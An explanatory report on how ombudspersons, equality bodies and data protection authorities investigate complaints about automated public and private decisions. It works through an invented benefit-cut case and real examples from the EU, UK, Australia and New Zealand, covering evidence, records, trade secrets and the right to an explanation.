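# How ombudspersons and complaint bodies investigate grievances caused by automated decisions

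## What complaint bodies are and how an investigation runs

A complaint body is an independent public office that takes complaints from individuals and can investigate them outside the courts. The best-known kind is the ombudsperson, who examines whether a public authority has acted lawfully, fairly and reasonably. More than 140 states have at least one, according to the Venice Commission's *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019), a standard from the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law. Many countries also have an equality body, which helps victims of discrimination, and a data protection authority, which enforces the law on personal data. All of these offices now receive complaints about automated decisions, such as those that stop a benefit, raise a tax debt or turn down a job application.

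### Automated decisions

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or largely determines. *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for government agencies by Australia's national ombudsperson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, counts systems that make the decision themselves, systems that recommend a decision to an official, and systems that only summarise a file or retrieve facts from another database. An official may therefore have signed a letter whose content a computer system had already determined. *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025), a study for the Council of Europe, notes that such mixed arrangements are very common.

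The systems fall into two types, and the difference matters a great deal to an investigator. A fixed-rule system applies conditions that people wrote in advance, known as business rules. For example, a program may calculate a pension or benefit payment from a formula in the statute. An investigator who obtains the rules can compare them with the statute.

A learned model finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, rather than following a list of conditions. An employer might train one on its hiring records and use it to rank applicants. If the firm mostly hired men in the past, the model may rank women lower, even though its code doesn't mention sex. Reading the code would reveal little, so the investigator has to test how the model treats different people.

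Most of the published record concerns systems that apply fixed rules. Public administrations in Europe seem to use these more widely than AI, some of which is still experimental, though Xenidis warns that information on what they use is patchy. Faults in written rules are probably also easier to find and prove, so the record may understate the problems learned models cause. A typical case is the Commonwealth Ombudsman's August 2025 report on a system that cancelled income support without regard to the job seeker's circumstances. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* (2025) subtitled its notice of the report "when the law is changed but the system isn't".

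Someone must still be accountable for a decision made by a computer. Under the Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), written for officials who commission new legislation, a law that permits automated decisions must name a responsible person by position or title, usually a minister or the head of the agency. The law then treats the computer's output as that person's decision.

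### The three main kinds of complaint body

An ombudsperson usually looks for maladministration, which means unlawful, unfair or unreasonable conduct by an authority. A benefit office that lawfully stops a payment may still have acted unfairly if nobody could understand its letter. Under the Venice Principles, an ombudsperson should have an enforceable right to see all relevant documents and databases, including confidential ones, and should be able to question officials. The ombudsperson makes recommendations, which the authority must answer but need not follow. The principles are not binding, so ombudspersons' actual powers vary.

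Equality bodies investigate only whether someone suffered discrimination on a protected ground such as sex, ethnic origin, disability or age. They can investigate private employers and shops as well as the state. In the European Union, their minimum powers come from the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499* (2024) and a sister directive on sex discrimination at work. A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own legislation. Under Directive 2024/1499, an equality body can hold an inquiry and obtain the information it needs to establish whether discrimination occurred. Each state chooses whether the result is a non-binding opinion or a binding decision. Depending on the country, the body can also sue in its own name, represent victims in court or support their claims.

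Under this design, the same institution may advise a victim and then judge the complaint, which creates some tension. The directive lets states assign the two jobs to separate bodies and requires internal safeguards where one body does both.

These powers may also not yet apply in every EU country. States had until 19 June 2026 to adopt the rules, and 22 of the 27 had not reported doing so in full, according to the European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* (2026). The Commission opened proceedings against them in July. *The EU takes legal action against Member States* (2026), by the disability network ENIL, explains that such proceedings can end with financial penalties from the EU's Court of Justice. A complainant in one of those countries may still depend on older and weaker national rules.

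Data protection authorities have the strongest powers. They enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, against companies and public offices. Under Article 58, an authority can audit an organisation, order it to hand over information, and enter its premises to inspect data-processing equipment. It can then order changes and impose fines. It judges whether the organisation handled personal data lawfully, which includes following the GDPR's limits on decisions made by computer alone. It may therefore be unable to act on a benefit refused under a bad rule if the data was handled properly.

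Side by side, the Venice Principles, the 2024 directive and the GDPR set out these powers:

| | Ombudsperson | Equality body | Data protection authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Public authorities, and private firms that deliver public services | Public and private bodies, in fields such as work, social security, goods and services | Almost any organisation that handles personal data |
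| Test | Maladministration; breach of human rights | Discrimination on a protected ground | Breach of personal data law |
| Evidence | All relevant documents and databases; interviews; entry to buildings | Information and documents needed to establish discrimination | Information, audits, personal data, premises and equipment |
| Do findings bind? | Usually not; the authority must respond | Depends on the country | Yes, subject to appeal |

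Some sectors have their own complaint schemes. Financial ombudsmen handle customers' complaints about private firms such as banks and insurers. In the United States, the Taxpayer Advocate Service is part of the federal tax agency and helps people in disputes with it.

### How they differ from courts, internal reviews and auditors

Ombudspersons charge nothing, which opens them to people who cannot afford to sue, as the Council of Europe's *25 “Venice Principles”* notes. The office also gathers the evidence, so the complainant does not have to build the case. The outcome is less certain, however, because an ombudsperson, unlike a court, normally cannot annul a decision.

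A complaint and a court case can interfere with each other. Under the Venice Principles, a complaint to an ombudsperson may suspend the deadline for going to court, but only if national law provides for it. Where it does not, a person who waits for the ombudsperson's answer can lose the right to sue. The 2024 directive also allows states to bar an equality body from investigating while a court is hearing the same case.

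In an internal review, a second official within the authority looks at the decision and can often replace it immediately, a power known as human override. This makes internal review the quickest remedy when it works. Automation complicates the process, and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells officials to consider whether a decision that a person substitutes for the computer's can itself be reviewed. Auditors examine whether a programme spends public money lawfully and well, and they report to parliament. They may condemn a system without settling any individual's case.

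### The stages of an investigation

An investigation runs through six stages: intake, evidence, test, finding, remedy and follow-up. An invented case shows how they connect.

Ms Dunne cleans offices and earns 900 euros every four weeks. She receives a benefit for people whose usual monthly earnings are below 1,200 euros. Her thirteen paydays a year average 975 euros a month, so she qualifies. But the benefit office's computer adds up the wages paid within each calendar month. In May her employer pays her on the 2nd and again on the 30th. The system records 1,800 euros, stops the benefit and sends a letter about "a change in your circumstances".

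Ms Dunne first asks the authority to reconsider. A clerk sees 1,800 euros on the screen and confirms the decision. Ms Dunne then complains to the ombudsperson, whose staff check at intake that the matter is within their mandate and that she has already raised it with the authority.

Many complaints go no further because they fall outside the office's mandate. The European Ombudsman, who oversees only the EU's own institutions, handled 3,490 new complaints in 2025 and opened inquiries into 480 of them, according to the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The office found 2,249 complaints to be outside its mandate, often because they had nothing to do with the EU administration. A national office that people already associate with benefits or taxes probably receives a smaller share of complaints it cannot take.

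Ms Dunne has only a letter that does not explain the decision. To gather evidence, the ombudsperson asks the benefit office for the computer's record of the decision, the wage data it used, the business rules in force that day and the clerk's notes. The legal powers matter most at this stage, because the person harmed rarely has the proof. The recitals to the 2024 directive make the same point about discrimination.

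The investigator tests the rule by comparing it with the statute. The statute uses usual monthly earnings, while the rule counts payments in a calendar month. The rule was therefore wrong, although the computer applied it correctly.

Another body would examine different questions in the same case. An equality body might ask whether women are more likely than men to be paid every four weeks. If they are, a neutral-looking rule could amount to indirect discrimination, and the benefit office might have to prove that it did not discriminate. A data protection authority would ask whether the clerk played any real part in the decision.

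**Finding.** The ombudsperson finds maladministration on two counts, because the rule was unlawful and the review consisted only of rereading the screen. Only 17 of the 405 inquiries that the European Ombudsman closed in 2025 ended in a finding of maladministration. In 255, the institution settled the matter or the parties reached at least a partial solution, and in 74 the office found no fault.

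A settlement helps the complainant but can leave the system unchanged. The benefit office could repay Ms Dunne as soon as the ombudsperson's first letter arrives, which would end her complaint. The same rule would then affect someone else the next month.

Many complaint bodies can also open an investigation on their own initiative, usually into a whole system. Data protection authorities do this too. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions, opens investigations after complaints and press reports or on its own initiative (EDPS, 2021). Nadine Mailloux, president of the International Ombudsman Institute, has argued in a speech that ombudspersons can no longer be content with individual decisions and must be able to investigate systems and "their programming logic". Wider inquiries are still rare at the European Ombudsman, where only one of the 492 inquiries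 opened in 2025 was a "strategic inquiry", the office's term for an inquiry into a wider problem.

**Remedy.** Ms Dunne should get her arrears and an apology. The benefit office should also correct the rule and find everyone else it affected, which is called remediation. The ombudsperson can only recommend these steps, but an equality body with binding powers could order some of them if it found discrimination.

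She has been without the money during the investigation. The European Ombudsman's inquiries took five months on average in 2025, and 4% took more than 18 months. From April 2027, a new regulation will set a target of 15 months for data protection cases that cross EU borders, or 12 months for simpler procedures, according to the journal eucrim.

The last stage is follow-up, when the ombudsperson checks whether the authority did what it promised. For cases closed in 2024, EU institutions accepted 89% of the European Ombudsman's proposed solutions and 78% of its suggestions for improvement, and the overall rate was 72%. These rates are high for an office that cannot compel anyone, but they count positive replies, which are only promises. In Ms Dunne's case, the ombudsperson would need to write again some months later and ask for the corrected rule, the number of people it had wrongly cut off,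 and proof that the authority had paid them.

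## How complaints arrive and when a body looks at the whole system

Ms Dunne, the cleaner in the invented case, complained, but many people in her position would not have. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to how many people a faulty system has harmed.

### Why many people never complain

The benefit office's letter to Ms Dunne gave "a change in your circumstances" as its reason and did not mention a computer. She could easily have concluded that she had filled in a form wrongly or earned more than she thought. It is hard to know how many people react this way, because those who blame themselves do not complain.

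People also cannot complain about a system they have never heard of, as the ombudsperson for New South Wales (NSW), Australia, pointed out in *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024). Agencies there had no express duty to disclose their use of automated decisions on their websites or in the reasons they gave to the person concerned. Someone who does not know what part a system played cannot properly decide whether to ask for a review. The ombudsperson also found that some agencies misjudged their own systems because they assumed that a process with a person anywhere in it did not count as automated.

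Many complaint bodies expect people to try the authority's own complaints procedure first. This makes sense where a clerk can fix the mistake, such as a mistyped date of birth. It helps much less when the fault lies in the business rules, as it did in Ms Dunne's case, and a person who has been refused twice may reasonably give up.

The UK has now written this step into law for complaints about personal data. Since June 2026 every organisation that handles such data must offer a way to complain, acknowledge each complaint within 30 days and investigate it, according to *New data protection complaints law now in force* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority. People who are unhappy with the answer can then go to the ICO. So can people whose complaint the organisation mishandles, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie in *ICO updates data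 protection complaints framework* (2026).

### Counting the systems and the complaints

The NSW Ombudsman commissioned university researchers to list every automated system that the state's public bodies used or planned to use within three years. They listed 275. In a letter to an Australian Senate committee, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the ombudsman described these systems as "in use or planned", so 275 is not a count of working systems.

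The count of tools is also almost certainly too low. The news site Cyber Daily reported that only about a quarter of the state's 439 public bodies took part. The researchers found another 702 possible tools in websites, procurement records and other public sources. The ombudsman had asked for voluntary answers and used no investigative powers. Few departments had a single unit that knew about all their systems, and some officials worried that publishing even a system's name could create a security risk.

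The NSW Ombudsman's introduction to the map does not give the number of complaints about the 275 systems. That number would be hard to work out, since a person who complains about a fine or a licence rarely knows what software was involved. In April 2024, one system led to a finding of maladministration. The state's debt agency, Revenue NSW, had used automation to take unpaid fines and other debts from people's bank accounts. That finding does not show that the other systems are sound, and the researchers did not check the agencies' descriptions.

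At the federal level, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) examined what the public could learn about agencies' use of automated decisions. For *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, published in January 2026, its staff searched the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and they were unclear about how. Staff found signs of automation at two more in outside sources such as press articles, but could not tell whether the remaining 17 automated decisions. None of the 23 had published a policy on automated decisions.

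The 17 agencies are not necessarily hiding anything. An agency may have legal authority to automate decisions without using it, and the OAIC did not ask the agencies directly. But the office wanted to test what a member of the public could find out, and the public has no better way to check.

Under Australia's Freedom of Information Act, an agency must not disadvantage a person by applying an unpublished rule if knowing the rule would have let the person lawfully avoid the disadvantage. If Ms Dunne had known that the computer counted wages by calendar month, she might have asked her employer to pay her on 1 June rather than 30 May. The OAIC recommended that agencies publish which decisions they automate, under which statute and with what kind of system. It has since updated its guidelines to put these recommendations into effect, according to its newsletter *ICON alert edition 30* (2026).

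### Who may complain, and about what

Admissibility rules determine which complaints a body can take up. The European Ombudsman, like the ombudsperson in Ms Dunne's case, takes up only matters within its mandate that the person has already raised with the institution. The ICO turns away complaints that are not about personal data, that belong with another regulator, or that concern only poor customer service. A complaint about an automated refusal can be rejected on any of these grounds if the complainant describes the refusal badly.

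Rules on standing determine who may complain. Under the GDPR, a person can complain about the use of their own data. A non-profit organisation can complain on their behalf, and EU states may let organisations act without being instructed by anyone affected. This matters for automated decisions because an organisation that advises hundreds of people may notice a pattern that none of them could see alone.

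Some problems have no individual victim. The European Ombudsman is examining how the European Commission oversees the private bodies that write technical standards for AI, after a civil society organisation complained that these bodies need not disclose who takes part. No individual could easily have shown personal harm from that. The office can also open an inquiry on its own initiative when a complaint comes from someone outside the EU who lacks standing.

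### Complaints that people write with AI

While some people never complain, others now find it much easier. Complaints to the European Ombudsman rose by 54% in 2025. The Ombudsman attributes part of the rise to AI tools, which tell people about the office and help them write to it, but does not estimate how large that part is.

Much of the advice was wrong. Inadmissible complaints rose by 86%, often because the complainant had not gone to the institution first. In many cases, the institution named was not responsible for the matter. Complaints outside the mandate rose by 62%.

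Complaints within the office's mandate also rose 42%, from 875 to 1,241, and the office opened 19% more inquiries. Chatbots therefore seem to bring in some people with real grievances who would otherwise not have complained. Handling the extra complaints takes staff time, and the office has only about 75 people, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

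In October 2025 the office stopped registering complaints that arrive by email and began sending a standard reply that directs people to an online form, which takes them through the conditions. The share of complaints outside the mandate fell from about 67% in the first ten months of the year to 47% in the last two. Some of that fall must come from the change in counting, since misdirected emails no longer enter the statistics. The form may also put off people who struggle with forms, who are often those most dependent on benefits.

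British ombudspersons are seeing the same thing. Civil Service World's *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* reports that British public bodies are also receiving AI-written requests for information that misquote the law.

### The dispute over triage in the UK

The ICO received 76,743 data protection complaints in 2025/26, up from 42,315 the year before, according to its *Performance overview*. The office had forecast at most 55,000. Until recently, its staff generally took cases in date order. When the ICO (2025) consulted on a new approach, it acknowledged that no dedicated team sorted the complaints, so one involving serious harm or many people could wait unnoticed in the queue.

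Under the *Data protection framework*, which the ICO introduced in February 2026, staff assess each complaint on arrival. They ask how much harm it involves, whether it affects children or others who need support, how many people it affects, and whether people had any choice about handing over their data. If they see no need for enquiries, they may just record the complaint "for information purposes". The complainant can ask for a review of that outcome.

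The ICO gives examples for its harm scale. Harm is low when an employer answers a request for personal data two days late, then apologises and supplies a missing document. It is moderate when an organisation wrongly tells a prospective employer that someone has a criminal conviction but corrects the mistake within a month. It is high when a school emails a child's medical details to every parent.

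Two campaign groups, the Good Law Project and the Open Rights Group, threatened to sue in June 2026. In *We're challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026), the Good Law Project accused the regulator of shelving every complaint it rates as low or moderate harm. That overstates the case, because harm is only one of several criteria and the ICO has promised not to exclude whole categories. The group also notes that the ICO has issued fewer than seven fines a year on average, against more than 220,000 complaints in six years. Fines are a narrow measure, since the ICO can also get an organisation to correct a record or release someone's data.

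The legal question is what counts as an investigation. UK law obliges the ICO to investigate complaints "to the extent appropriate" and to tell complainants the outcome. The campaigners' solicitors, Mishcon de Reya, accept in their *Proposed Claim for Judicial Review* (2026) that the ICO may choose how far to investigate, but deny that it may decline to investigate at all. They rely partly on an EU Court of Justice ruling that a complaint to a data protection authority is more than a petition and must effectively protect the person's rights. According to the Good Law Project, the ICO replied that its screening is itself an investigation and that it has "exclusive discretion" over its resources.

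In *Delo*, decided in 2023, the Court of Appeal gave the ICO considerable discretion, holding that it need not rule on every complaint and may stop once it has formed a view on how likely a breach is. Mishcon de Reya uses this ruling to argue against the ICO's practice, because staff who log a complaint when the harm looks slight have formed no view on whether anyone broke the law. This seems a better argument than the one from EU case law, which British courts usually follow but which has not bound them since Brexit.

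The ICO's practical reasons are harder to dismiss. In its summary of responses to the consultation, it described its old model as "stretched to its limit" and argued that it should intervene where the risk of harm is greatest. It has admitted that even some high-harm cases may have to wait when volumes are high. Some respondents feared that organisations would take the law less seriously once they knew the ICO would not pursue minor complaints. The ICO disagreed, arguing that quicker action on serious cases would give organisations more reason to comply. Civil Service World's *ICO warns of growing backlog and insufficient funds* (2026) reported the ICO's August warning that it lacked the money to meet demand.

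Staff judge harm from what the complainant writes, which is a problem when the decision was automated. Ms Dunne could describe her lost income, but she could not know that the same rule had cut off other people, the fact most likely to get her complaint a closer look.

### What prompts an investigation of the whole system

A jump in complaints is the most obvious trigger for looking at the whole system. Complaints surged over Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their income, and over a tool that assesses older Australians for care. Since late July 2026, ICO staff have had to review what they know about an organisation when it draws 12 complaints within a month. They may then offer guidance, monitor the organisation or refer it for stronger action.

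A fixed threshold is easy to apply but crude. A large bank might reach 12 complaints in an ordinary month, while a small council with a badly faulty system might never reach it. The ICO accepts that a high count does not prove a breach, and it reviews the threshold every quarter. It does not reopen cases it has closed and logged, so the people whose complaints expose a fault may not benefit from its discovery.

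Evidence from advocacy groups can also prompt an investigation, though the regulator decides whether to act. Digital rights groups pressed the ICO over the UK's electronic visas, which sometimes showed the wrong immigration status. Between April and October 2025 people sent the Home Office 116,011 enquiries about these visas, and 81,461 concerned errors that officials had to address, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). The figures came out in a court case that the challengers lost. In April 2026 critics were still accusing the ICO of delaying its decision on whether to open a formal investigation.

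Organisations sometimes report their own failures. The ICO received 17,431 reports of data breaches in 2025/26, up from 12,412. The GDPR requires these reports when a security failure exposes, alters or destroys personal data and puts people at risk. A benefit rule based on a misreading of the statute is usually not such a breach, so an agency that discovers one may have no similar duty to tell anyone. Requiring agencies to report these errors would probably reveal them sooner than waiting for complaints.

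An ombudsperson can act on these signs only if the law allows it. Those in Northern Ireland and Wales can open investigations on their own initiative, but public-sector ombudspersons in England generally cannot. The UK's Ethics and Integrity Commission, which advises on standards in public life, chose this as the topic of its first review. The review started from a series of scandals in which public bodies missed early warnings, including the Horizon scandal, in which faulty accounting software led the Post Office to prosecute innocent branch managers.

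Ewen Fergusson, a member of the Ethics and Integrity Commission, wrote in its *Ombudsman Review* in November 2026 that the commission had heard from more than 150 members of the public. The evidence so far suggests that the Northern Irish and Welsh powers have helped to uncover the mistreatment of people whose circumstances keep them from complaining. Fergusson also warns that large inquiries could draw staff away from individual cases while AI is adding to the caseload. The final report is due in February 2027.

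## Obtaining the records, the rules and the explanation

The records that would settle Ms Dunne's complaint are with the benefit office or a company that works for it. The investigation depends on whether they still exist and whether the law gives anyone a way to get them.

### What an investigator needs

| Record | Who usually holds it | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The person's input data, such as wages and pay dates | The authority, or whoever supplied the data, such as an employer or credit agency | A later update overwrote it, or the system kept only totals |
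| The version of the rules or model in force that day | The authority's IT staff or the software supplier | A new version replaced it, or the supplier claims a trade secret |
| Logs of what the system did and what staff changed | The authority or the company that hosts the system | Nobody switched logging on, or the storage period ran out |
| Test results | The developers | Nobody ran the tests, or the supplier keeps them private |
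| Legal advice | The authority's lawyers or a ministry | Nobody asked for any, or the authority claims legal privilege |
| The contract with the supplier | The authority's purchasing staff | A confidentiality clause covers it, or another agency bought the system |

The version in force is probably the easiest to lose, because developers update software often. The program that investigators see in October may not be the one that stopped Ms Dunne's benefit. If they have the old version and the old data, they can rerun the decision and check whether the result is the same. Otherwise they have to work out the rule from its results. For a learned model, the version also includes the numbers it learned in training and the cut-off score at which it flags or refuses someone.

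Even a partial release can be useful. In France, campaigners used freedom of information law to ask the family benefits agency, CNAF, about a system that scores claimants for risk. Xenidis reports that they got the source code of former models but not the current one, and partly redacted lists of variables. A former model doesn't help a claimant whom the agency is scoring now, but it may be the right one for a complaint about an old decision. In Australia, the public also got only part of the algorithm that assesses older people for care, and in the Netherlands an audit of the exam-monitoring software Proctorio stayed unpublished.

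Legal advice can show what the authority knew. A finding that a benefit office misread the statute is much more serious if its own lawyers had warned it about the rule. An authority therefore has a strong motive to withhold such advice, and Australian departments did withhold information from the ombudsperson who investigated Robodebt.

### Powers to compel, and the duty to keep records

Complaint bodies can usually demand documents. New Zealand's Ombudsman can compel any person to provide information relevant to an investigation, even someone bound by a duty of secrecy.

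These powers cannot produce a record that nobody made. New Zealand addresses this partly through its Public Records Act, which requires agencies to keep full and accurate records of their affairs, including work they contract out, and forbids them to destroy those records without the Chief Archivist's authority. An agency there cannot easily claim that only the supplier knows how the system worked.

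In a February 2026 letter replying to a member of the public, the Ombudsman's office explained how this applies to AI. Office of the Ombudsman's *The OIA and algorithm-based decision-making* (2026) puts the onus on the agency to show that its decision was reasonable, justified on the facts and sufficiently documented. If the records are incomplete, or the agency cannot explain what it did, the Ombudsman "may not be persuaded" that the decision was sound.

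This rule is valuable to complainants because, without it, a missing log would be the investigator's problem and an agency with poor records would be safer than one with good ones. The letter is general guidance, not a finding against any agency, and how strictly the office applies it will become clear only from actual cases.

The office also said it may expect an agency to show that the system considered only relevant factors, and that the person had a chance to comment on damaging information they did not know about. Where the law gives an official a choice, the office may also expect the agency to show that the system's output did not in effect take that choice away. This would be hard to show in Ms Dunne's case, where the clerk read a figure off a screen and confirmed the decision.

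### New Zealand's right to see the internal rules

People affected by a decision can also ask for some of this material themselves. Section 22 of New Zealand's Official Information Act gives them a right to documents containing the internal rules that an agency uses to make decisions about people. The committee that drafted the law in 1981 called such rules "internal law" and had in mind manuals, circulars and desk files that officials knew and used.

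When decisions are automated, staff may no longer know the rules. The condition that added up Ms Dunne's wages by calendar month, for example, may exist only in code that no clerk has read. The Act defines a document broadly enough to include information stored on a computer, and the Ombudsman's office applies section 22 to automated systems. The office advises agencies to keep a clear record of the parameters or instructions they give an AI system, and to be able to produce any document containing them on demand.

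That works well for business rules, and for the written instructions an agency gives a chatbot. It is less clear what section 22 covers in a learned model. A model may learn from past cases to treat a certain postcode as a warning sign, without anyone at the agency instructing it to. The agency could then hand over everything it told the developers and still not disclose the pattern that decided the case.

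Section 23 comes closer because it covers reasons. A person directly affected by a decision can ask, within a reasonable time, why the agency made it. The agency must then give a written statement that sets out its findings on the important facts, refers to the information behind them, and gives its actual reasons at the time, without improving them in hindsight.

The office draws practical conclusions from this for agencies that use AI:

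- If a system searches a large file for the important facts, the agency needs a record of the facts it picked out and of the material it considered.
- If an official decides with AI assistance, the agency should explain what the AI was doing and what part it played.
- If the system decides alone, the agency still needs the real reasons.

An agency could not meet this duty by asking a chatbot months later why it had reached a result. The chatbot would generate a new explanation, which might be plausible but have little to do with how it produced the original result.

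Both rights help only people who know to ask. According to Xenidis, Finland goes further by requiring public bodies to publish information about their automated decision systems on their websites and to tell people about the use of such a system when making a decision.

### The right to an explanation: a phone contract for 10 euros a month

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people in the EU can ask any organisation that makes automated decisions about them for "meaningful information about the logic involved". It was unclear how much this covered until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in 2025.

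A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

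The company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that she could not understand her score from that, and that the company had broken the GDPR. The ruling became final, but the company provided nothing more. CK asked Vienna's city council to enforce the ruling, but the council refused, saying the company had already done enough.

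CK sued again, and Vienna's Administrative Court appointed an expert to say what the company had to hand over. The expert's list included the personal data used for each factor, the mathematical formula, the value the company gave CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, which would let CK check whether the explanation was true.

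The court had good reason to want the company's explanation checked. The information the company gave CK showed a very good credit standing, but its real assessment had led the operator to think she could not pay 10 euros a month. The court reasoned that the right to an explanation would be useless if a company could give a false one without anyone noticing. In 2022 it asked the EU Court what the GDPR requires.

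The EU Court answered in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won her first case. It held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the system worked and of the result it reached. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied and show CK which of her data were used. It must also be short and easy to understand, so neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company cannot avoid this duty by arguing that its system is complicated.

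The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different data would have changed the result. An explanation to Ms Dunne might read, "We would have continued your benefit if your employer had paid you on 1 June rather than 30 May." This would be far more useful to her than a page of code because it immediately shows the fault.

It works so well because her case depends on one simple rule. A credit score may combine dozens of factors, and an explanation that a higher income would have changed the result doesn't show whether the formula is accurate or fair. The person also has to trust that the statement is true. Under the EU Court's ruling, CK can check her own data through the general right of access and see the credit profile that the operator received, and the company must explain why that profile differs from the score it sent her. But the Court did not adopt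 the expert's list, and someone else will often have to check the calculation itself.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula could easily qualify. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a business secret.

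The EU Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see, but it cannot withhold everything.

Most importantly, the company no longer judges its own claim. The authority can look at the formula and the other people's scores, and so make the check that CK could not. But CK has to rely on the authority's skill and diligence, because she may never see the evidence. The Court also gave no standard for the weighing, so authorities in different countries may well reach different answers on similar formulas.

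Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's Datenschutzbehörde (2025) wrote to the trade association for financial services about what the ruling meant for credit scoring. In a later case, published by the campaign group noyb (2025), the authority found that a company had acted unlawfully by automatically calculating a person's "RiskIndicator" and passing it on. The company had also failed to give that person meaningful information about the logic behind the calculation.

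Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since confirmed that people can demand an explanation of the logic behind an automated decision only if the decision has actually been made and has a legal or similarly serious effect on them (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). People who want to check a score before they apply for a loan can still ask for their data, but may have to wait for a refusal before they can find out how the score works.

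### The Polish company and the evaluators who used AI

Records can be harder to obtain when an official or outside expert uses an AI tool privately, because the authority never had the system and so may not have the records. This was the problem in the European Ombudsman's case 2979/2025/MIK.

A Polish company applied for funding from the EIC Accelerator, part of the EU's research programme Horizon Europe, in the round that closed in November 2023. EISMEA, the agency that runs the Accelerator, uses outside experts to evaluate proposals. It rejected the application, and the company suspected that the experts had used AI. EISMEA investigated and found that some of them had used AI systems to edit their reviews and research background information.

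The company complained to the European Ombudsman in October 2025. According to the Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry, *How the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA)*, the company argued that the use of AI might have made the evaluation unfair. It also feared that the experts had disclosed its confidential business information by putting parts of the proposal into an outside company's system. It asked for compensation and for clearer rules.

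The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, declined to investigate the evaluation itself, the alleged disclosure or the claim for compensation. She considered EISMEA's explanation of how it had evaluated the proposal clear and reasonable. EISMEA had also pointed out that the company could submit an improved version, and that proposals should generally not contain confidential information without a clear note restricting its use.

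The company could fairly object that Anjinho turned down its individual complaint before her staff had seen the best available evidence on it. In the same letter, she asked to inspect the messages between EISMEA and the experts about their use of AI. The Ombudsman cannot order a new evaluation, but a finding that AI had influenced the reviews would have strengthened the company's position.

The European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry into the wider problem in February 2026, against both EISMEA and the European Commission, which had written some of the rules. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning AI use in evaluation of EU funding proposals* (2026) states that the inquiry concerns whether the two had put sufficient safeguards in place. In March 2024, the office had already begun to look at the Commission's own use of AI in decisions.

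Her staff asked for the rules on evaluators' use of AI, any other material the experts had received, and any assessment of the risks. They also asked whether EISMEA was considering adding terms on AI to the experts' contracts, whether experts had to disclose their use of it, whether EISMEA ever checked without first receiving a complaint, and how it had dealt with any other complaints. EISMEA had two weeks to send the documents and until 20 March to arrange a meeting.

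As in the trade secrets ruling, the investigators could see more than the complainant. The Ombudsman promised not to share documents that EISMEA marked confidential without its agreement. Her office also deletes such documents soon after an inquiry ends, so the company could not count on obtaining them later.

On 30 October 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission to strengthen accountability and transparency in how outside experts use AI. The title of the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation* (2026) indicates that this includes better records. The inquiry had taken almost nine months, well above the office's average. Her request concerns future evaluations and does not change the Polish company's result.

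Asking for better records was probably right, as a comparison with another EU funder shows. The European Research Council (ERC) issued detailed rules for its reviewers in March 2026. Under the ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), reviewers may use AI to polish their language or search for information on a topic. They may not use it to assess a proposal, or to summarise one instead of reading it in full. They also may not upload any part of a proposal to an online tool such as ChatGPT, which the ERC treats as a breach of confidentiality.

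The AI use that EISMEA's experts admitted to could be acceptable under such rules, as long as they uploaded nothing from the proposal. The text an expert typed would show whether they asked only for grammar corrections or also for an opinion, but that text, if it still exists, is in the expert's own account with an AI company. Without a record made at the time, the funder can do little more than ask the expert, and a rejected applicant can find out even less.

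### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on the development and use of AI, gives people and complaint bodies some further ways to get information. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services such as benefits.

Under Article 85, anyone who has reason to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks whether products on sale follow the rules. The complainant need not be a victim, so advocacy groups can complain too. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the complainant to a ruling or a remedy.

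Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation must explain clearly and meaningfully, on request, what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also applies where an official made the final decision. It is available only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

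Under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents that the Act requires. Each member state lists its qualifying bodies. The article's original wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 77 Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights* (2024), covered documentation about high-risk systems and did not limit whom a body could ask.

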